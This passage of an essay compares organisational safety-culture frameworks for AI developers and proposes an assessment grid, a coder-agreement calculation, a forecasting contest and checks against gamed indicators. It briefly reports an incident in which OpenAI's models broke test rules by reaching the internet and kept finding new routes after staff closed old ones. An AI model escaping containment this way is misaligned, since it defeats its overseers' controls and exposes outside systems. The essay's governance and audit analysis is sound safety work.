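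Hopkins usefully warns that an inquiry using the symbolic frame may stop once an investigator says that staff ignored a rule because of a "culture of casual compliance". He would treat the phrase as a description and ask why the culture exists. The answer might be poor supervision, a bonus or a rule that nobody can follow. But his own account can also be hard to disprove, because if a new structure fails to change behaviour, a supporter can always say that managers did not enforce it.

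### MIT's three lenses

The closest relative of the four frames comes from an MBA course at MIT. Carroll (2006), in *The Three Lenses*, describes the lenses as follows:

- **Strategic design:** People design organisations to achieve agreed goals. Change comes when the design no longer fits the environment or its parts pull in different directions.
- **Political:** Organisations are contests for power and autonomy. Change comes when power shifts.
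- **Cultural:** Organisations are shared assumptions and identities. Change comes when something challenges the assumptions or people find a new interpretation.

Unlike the four frames, the three lenses do not include a human resource category. Having only three categories removes some of the overlap that troubles researchers who use the four frames. But OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident had the fewest remedies for employees' workload and fear, and an analyst using only the three lenses might overlook the same gap.

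Carroll, who has worked extensively on nuclear safety, discusses the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut in his lecture *Organizational Change*. Managers there had intimidated employees who raised concerns, and in 1996 the US nuclear regulator ordered the plant to let workers raise safety issues without retaliation and to accept independent oversight. The plant's leaders responded with new values, a new management team and a stronger programme for employee concerns. Carroll criticises them for starting with strategic design and accepting other people's description of the problem, with little diagnosis of their own.

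Events such as the improper dismissal of some contractors forced Millstone's senior managers to reconsider their approach. They created an executive review board and trained every manager. Carroll and Hatakenaka, in *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, attribute the recovery to several forces, including the regulator's unprecedented intervention. The lenses help describe this history, but the managers don't seem to have used them. The case also suggests that OpenAI's October dismissals might have a different result, because Millstone's leaders had to satisfy a regulator and an independent overseer before restarting the plant, while OpenAI faces no comparable test.

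These frameworks can work together. Carroll and Leveson were both investigators on *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005). The next table compares their approaches with the others.

| Framework | Main cause of failure | Evidence to collect | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson's systems theory | Inadequate control, often because of missing information or a wrong model | Who controls what, and what they can observe | Redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise, or add controls and feedback |
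| High-reliability research | People dismiss small anomalies | Near misses and how staff responded | Investigate early and rehearse failures |
| Hopkins | Structure and incentives reward something other than safety | Reporting lines, budgets and bonuses | Give safety staff authority and reward useful reports |
| Three lenses | Poor design, conflicting interests or unexamined assumptions | Formal structure, stakeholders and shared beliefs | Diagnose through all three before acting |
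| Four frames | Any of these, or unmet human needs | All of the above, plus workload and skills | Combine remedies from several frames |

The four frames are the broadest framework, but they help least in deciding which cause matters. Leveson's method is more precise about a particular test or alert, and Hopkins gives the most specific advice to a chief executive.

### Culture is not an operating system

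All five approaches are open to a misuse that Kroll, Smart and colleagues warned against in *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026). Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they criticise engineers for treating culture as something to install, like an operating system. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the success of the intervention depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

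A company could misuse the four frames in the same way, by adding one rule, one training course, one committee and one ceremony. Kroll and colleagues give the example of an official critic. In experiments, devil's advocates have had limited effects when their dissent wasn't authentic or the team saw it as a formality. A critic without independence, information, protection or influence may only make a decision look better scrutinised than it was.

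They find a better model in the "error budget" that Google's reliability engineers use. The engineers and company leaders agree in advance how much failure a service may have. If the service exceeds that amount, new features have to wait. Leaders can still override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. Politics still plays a part, but people have the argument when nobody is waiting for a launch.

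An AI developer could adopt the same idea by deciding beforehand what would make it stop its evaluations. But Falzone and Sloss explain that error budgets suit brief service failures better than losses that must never happen, for which the budget is zero. With a zero budget for escapes, OpenAI would have stopped its tests in May, when staff first saw models break the rules by reaching the internet. Kroll and colleagues add that Google accepts the discipline of error budgets because outages hurt its business. They expect such a commitment to need outside enforcement where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

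Their evidence comes mostly from well-known disasters. These cases show that rushed work and suppressed bad news can precede an accident, but not how often companies with the same problems avoid one. They also reject questions about risk from AI itself and insist that AI systems are less novel than many people believe. The Hugging Face breach complicates that view, since OpenAI's models kept finding new routes after staff closed the old ones. Rismani and colleagues, who also come from system safety, concluded that changing capabilities need special attention.

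### A partial assessment grid

An assessor who uses the four frames without introducing a checklist still needs things to observe. LearnSafe (2002), a European research project on nuclear plants, took a similar approach. It combined five interacting systems (technology, individual, group, organisation and environment) with administrative, political and cultural views of the organisation.

The grid below is a proposal for AI developers. It leaves a cell empty where no good indicator is available, because a weak one would make the assessment look more complete than it is.

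| Frame | Individual | Team | Company | Industry and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | | Time from a severe alert to a pause | Whether the head of safety reports to the chief executive | Share of serious incidents reported by the legal deadline |
| Human resource | Share of staff who think colleagues worry too much about blame | Unreviewed alerts per person on call | | |
| Political | Pay and careers of people who raised concerns, a year later | How often junior staff stop a senior researcher's run | Length and cost of the delays that safety staff obtain | Whether outside evaluators can publish unwelcome findings |
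| Symbolic | Share of staff who feel responsible for the whole company's safety | | Which reports leaders praise in public | |

The two survey items are slightly adapted from a questionnaire described in Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*. Carroll helped design it in 1996 for the engineering department of an American nuclear plant. Of 130 employees, 115 replied. Of those, 99 per cent agreed that safety and quality were as much their responsibility as anyone's, but 85 per cent thought that too many people at the plant worried about being blamed for mistakes. Half agreed that senior management made workers uncomfortable about raising concerns.

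Carroll's team asked employees to explain these answers, because a score could have several explanations. A high score on the item about blame could mean that managers blamed people unfairly, that staff worried too much, or that staff made too many mistakes. Employees met in groups of four to ten, with supervisors in separate groups, and the only notes were on a flip chart that everyone could see. The team learned from these discussions that staff did not share one understanding of safety and that supervisors lacked the resources for their growing duties. It also recognised that a survey is an intervention, because employees watch closely to see whether management wants to learn from it or to please the regulator.

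Another starting point is a hospital survey from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. As Clay-Williams and colleagues describe it, the survey measures seven dimensions within a unit, including staffing, openness and non-punitive responses to errors, and three across the whole hospital: teamwork across units, management support, and handoffs. It therefore already separates the team from the organization. Judging by their names, none of the ten dimensions directly covers who gains when the hospital cuts corners, which the political row of the grid would prompt an assessor to ask.

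An assessor who relies on published documents can miss even more. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50 per cent for risk culture because its framework mentioned employee surveys. But the passage they quote is about surveys on what staff expect from future AI, such as gains in capability, not about whether staff feel able to stop a dangerous test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have access to staff interviews and governance records. It recommends examining slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, and again after a serious incident or a major release. The grid could follow the same timetable, with alert times taken from company logs every week and interviews held once a year and after an incident.

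### Agreement between two coders

Much of the evidence will come from interviews, and someone has to assign each statement to a frame. If two people assign the statements in the same interview differently, the count for each frame may reflect the readers more than the company.

Suppose two coders each sort 100 statements. Both put 40 per cent under the structural frame, 30 per cent under the human resource frame, 20 per cent under the political frame and 10 per cent under the symbolic frame. They give the same answer for 70 statements. Some of that agreement would occur even if they sorted at random in those proportions. To find how much, multiply the coders' shares for each frame and add the results:

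0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.30

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders' kappa was 0.57, so they share some understanding of the frames but disagree too often for small differences between companies to be reliable.

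The correction matters especially for AI developers, whose documents are mostly structural passages. If both coders put 80 per cent of statements under the structural frame and the rest under the political frame, chance agreement would be 68 per cent. The same 70 per cent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.06.

Because many statements fit several frames, it would be better to ask the coders whether each of the four frames fits a statement, yes or no, and calculate kappa for each frame separately. They should practise on material from another company and discuss their disagreements before the coding begins. High agreement would not prove the coders right, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

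### A forecasting contest

People can use any of these frameworks to explain an accident convincingly after it happens, so a fairer test is which of them helps people predict what will happen next.

Researchers could recruit eighteen teams of similarly experienced analysts and randomly assign three teams to each of six approaches. Five approaches would be the frameworks in the comparison table, and the sixth would be to use no particular framework, to show what good analysts can do unaided. All teams would study the same developer for the same length of time. Each team would choose its own questions, because a framework is useful partly for the questions it leads people to ask. One group of interviewers could put all the teams' questions to staff, so that staff wouldn't face eighteen rounds of interviews.

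The researchers would pick 20 safety practices, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Each team would state the probability that each practice will lapse within a year. An STPA team might focus on whether responders get the right information during those 30 minutes. A team following Hopkins might check whose bonus depends on finishing the run, while a team using the four frames might also ask what staff learned from the October dismissals.

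Everyone would need a definition of "lapse" in advance. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld found that NASA's system safety programme had kept its name while most of its important functions disappeared or went to contractors. The definition should therefore depend on what staff do, not on whether a practice keeps its name. At the end of the year, judges who haven't seen the forecasts would apply the definition and note whether the practice had faced any of the strains that test durability.

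A simple way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting a lapse as 1 and survival as 0, so lower scores are better. A team that gave an 80 per cent chance to a practice that lapsed would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a team that said 50 per cent would score 0.25. If six of the 20 practices lapsed, a team that had said 30 per cent every time would average 0.21 without knowing anything about any particular practice. For a framework to be useful, the teams using it have to average less than 0.21 and less than the teams that had no framework.

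The researchers would have to repeat the contest at several developers before declaring a winner, because one team could succeed by chance. If the eighteen teams only had to predict "lapse" or "survive" and did so by tossing coins, each would have about a 6 per cent chance of getting at least 14 of the 20 right, but the chance that at least one team would do so is about two in three. The practices at one company are also likely to fail together, for example after a change of chief executive.

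The forecasts must stay secret during the year, or the company may step in to save a practice because a team predicted it would fail. But researchers who discover an immediate danger have to report it, even though this spoils part of the experiment. They could then remove the affected practice from every team's score.

A framework could win this contest and still give poor advice. For instance, a team might correctly predict that every practice without its own budget will lapse, but not know how to get executives to fund these practices. Testing the advice would require a trial in which some teams or companies follow it and others don't, like the trial of hospital units proposed earlier.

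### How people could game the indicators

Once pay or reputation depends on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the number without making anything safer. They may not think of it as cheating. A manager who is sure an alert is harmless may honestly prefer to call it minor. This table gives examples from the grid and some checks.

| Indicator | How someone could game it | What would limit this |
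|---|---|---|
| Time from a severe alert to a pause | Managers label fewer alerts severe | Outsiders grade a random sample of all alerts |
| Survey answers | Managers pick a good week or warn that a low score will cost jobs | An outside body sets the date and keeps individual answers |
| Delays that safety staff obtain | Managers credit safety staff with a delay the product needed anyway | Auditors compare launch schedules from before and after the objection |
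| Careers of people who raised concerns | The company promotes one famous critic and eases out the rest | Auditors follow everyone who raised a concern, including those who left |
| Reports that leaders praise | Staff report safe, flattering problems | Someone outside the reporting line helps choose |

Staff can distort results too. Some may give every survey item a low score to punish an unpopular manager, or file a complaint to damage a rival's project. Interviews help detect this, because it is easier to tick a box than to invent a detailed example that colleagues can check.

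The number of reports is a particularly bad target, because employees can send in trivial reports if managers demand more and keep quiet if managers want fewer. Hopkins advises Boeing not to set any target, because too many reports would swamp the system. Instead, every three months, a panel at each site would choose the report that most helped to reveal a serious problem and award its writer $1,000 or more.

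This rewards quality, but the panel could pass over a report that would embarrass the senior manager who announces the prize. Including a panel member from another site would make that harder. An auditor could also compare employees' reports with problems that monitoring software or outsiders found. If outsiders keep finding serious problems that no employee reported, a small number of employee reports is not reassuring.

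Measures based on documents are easy to game because a company can produce any number of them. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large amount of irrelevant or incorrect paperwork can be worse than none, since it can hide who made a decision and what risk they accepted. An auditor should choose a few decisions and trace each one from the first warning to the final approval, instead of counting policies.

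The auditors also need protection from pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria and disclose their financial ties. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people who move between a developer and an audit firm would have to wait before taking certain roles. Auditors could publish what they measure, so that staff can learn from it, but keep secret which alerts, teams and decisions they will examine.

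Even with these precautions, a company should not tie bonuses to the answers in a survey like Carroll's. Employees at the nuclear plant he studied admitted that they were worried about blame, which was useful because it started a conversation. If their supervisors had stood to lose money over it, some might have given a more reassuring answer.
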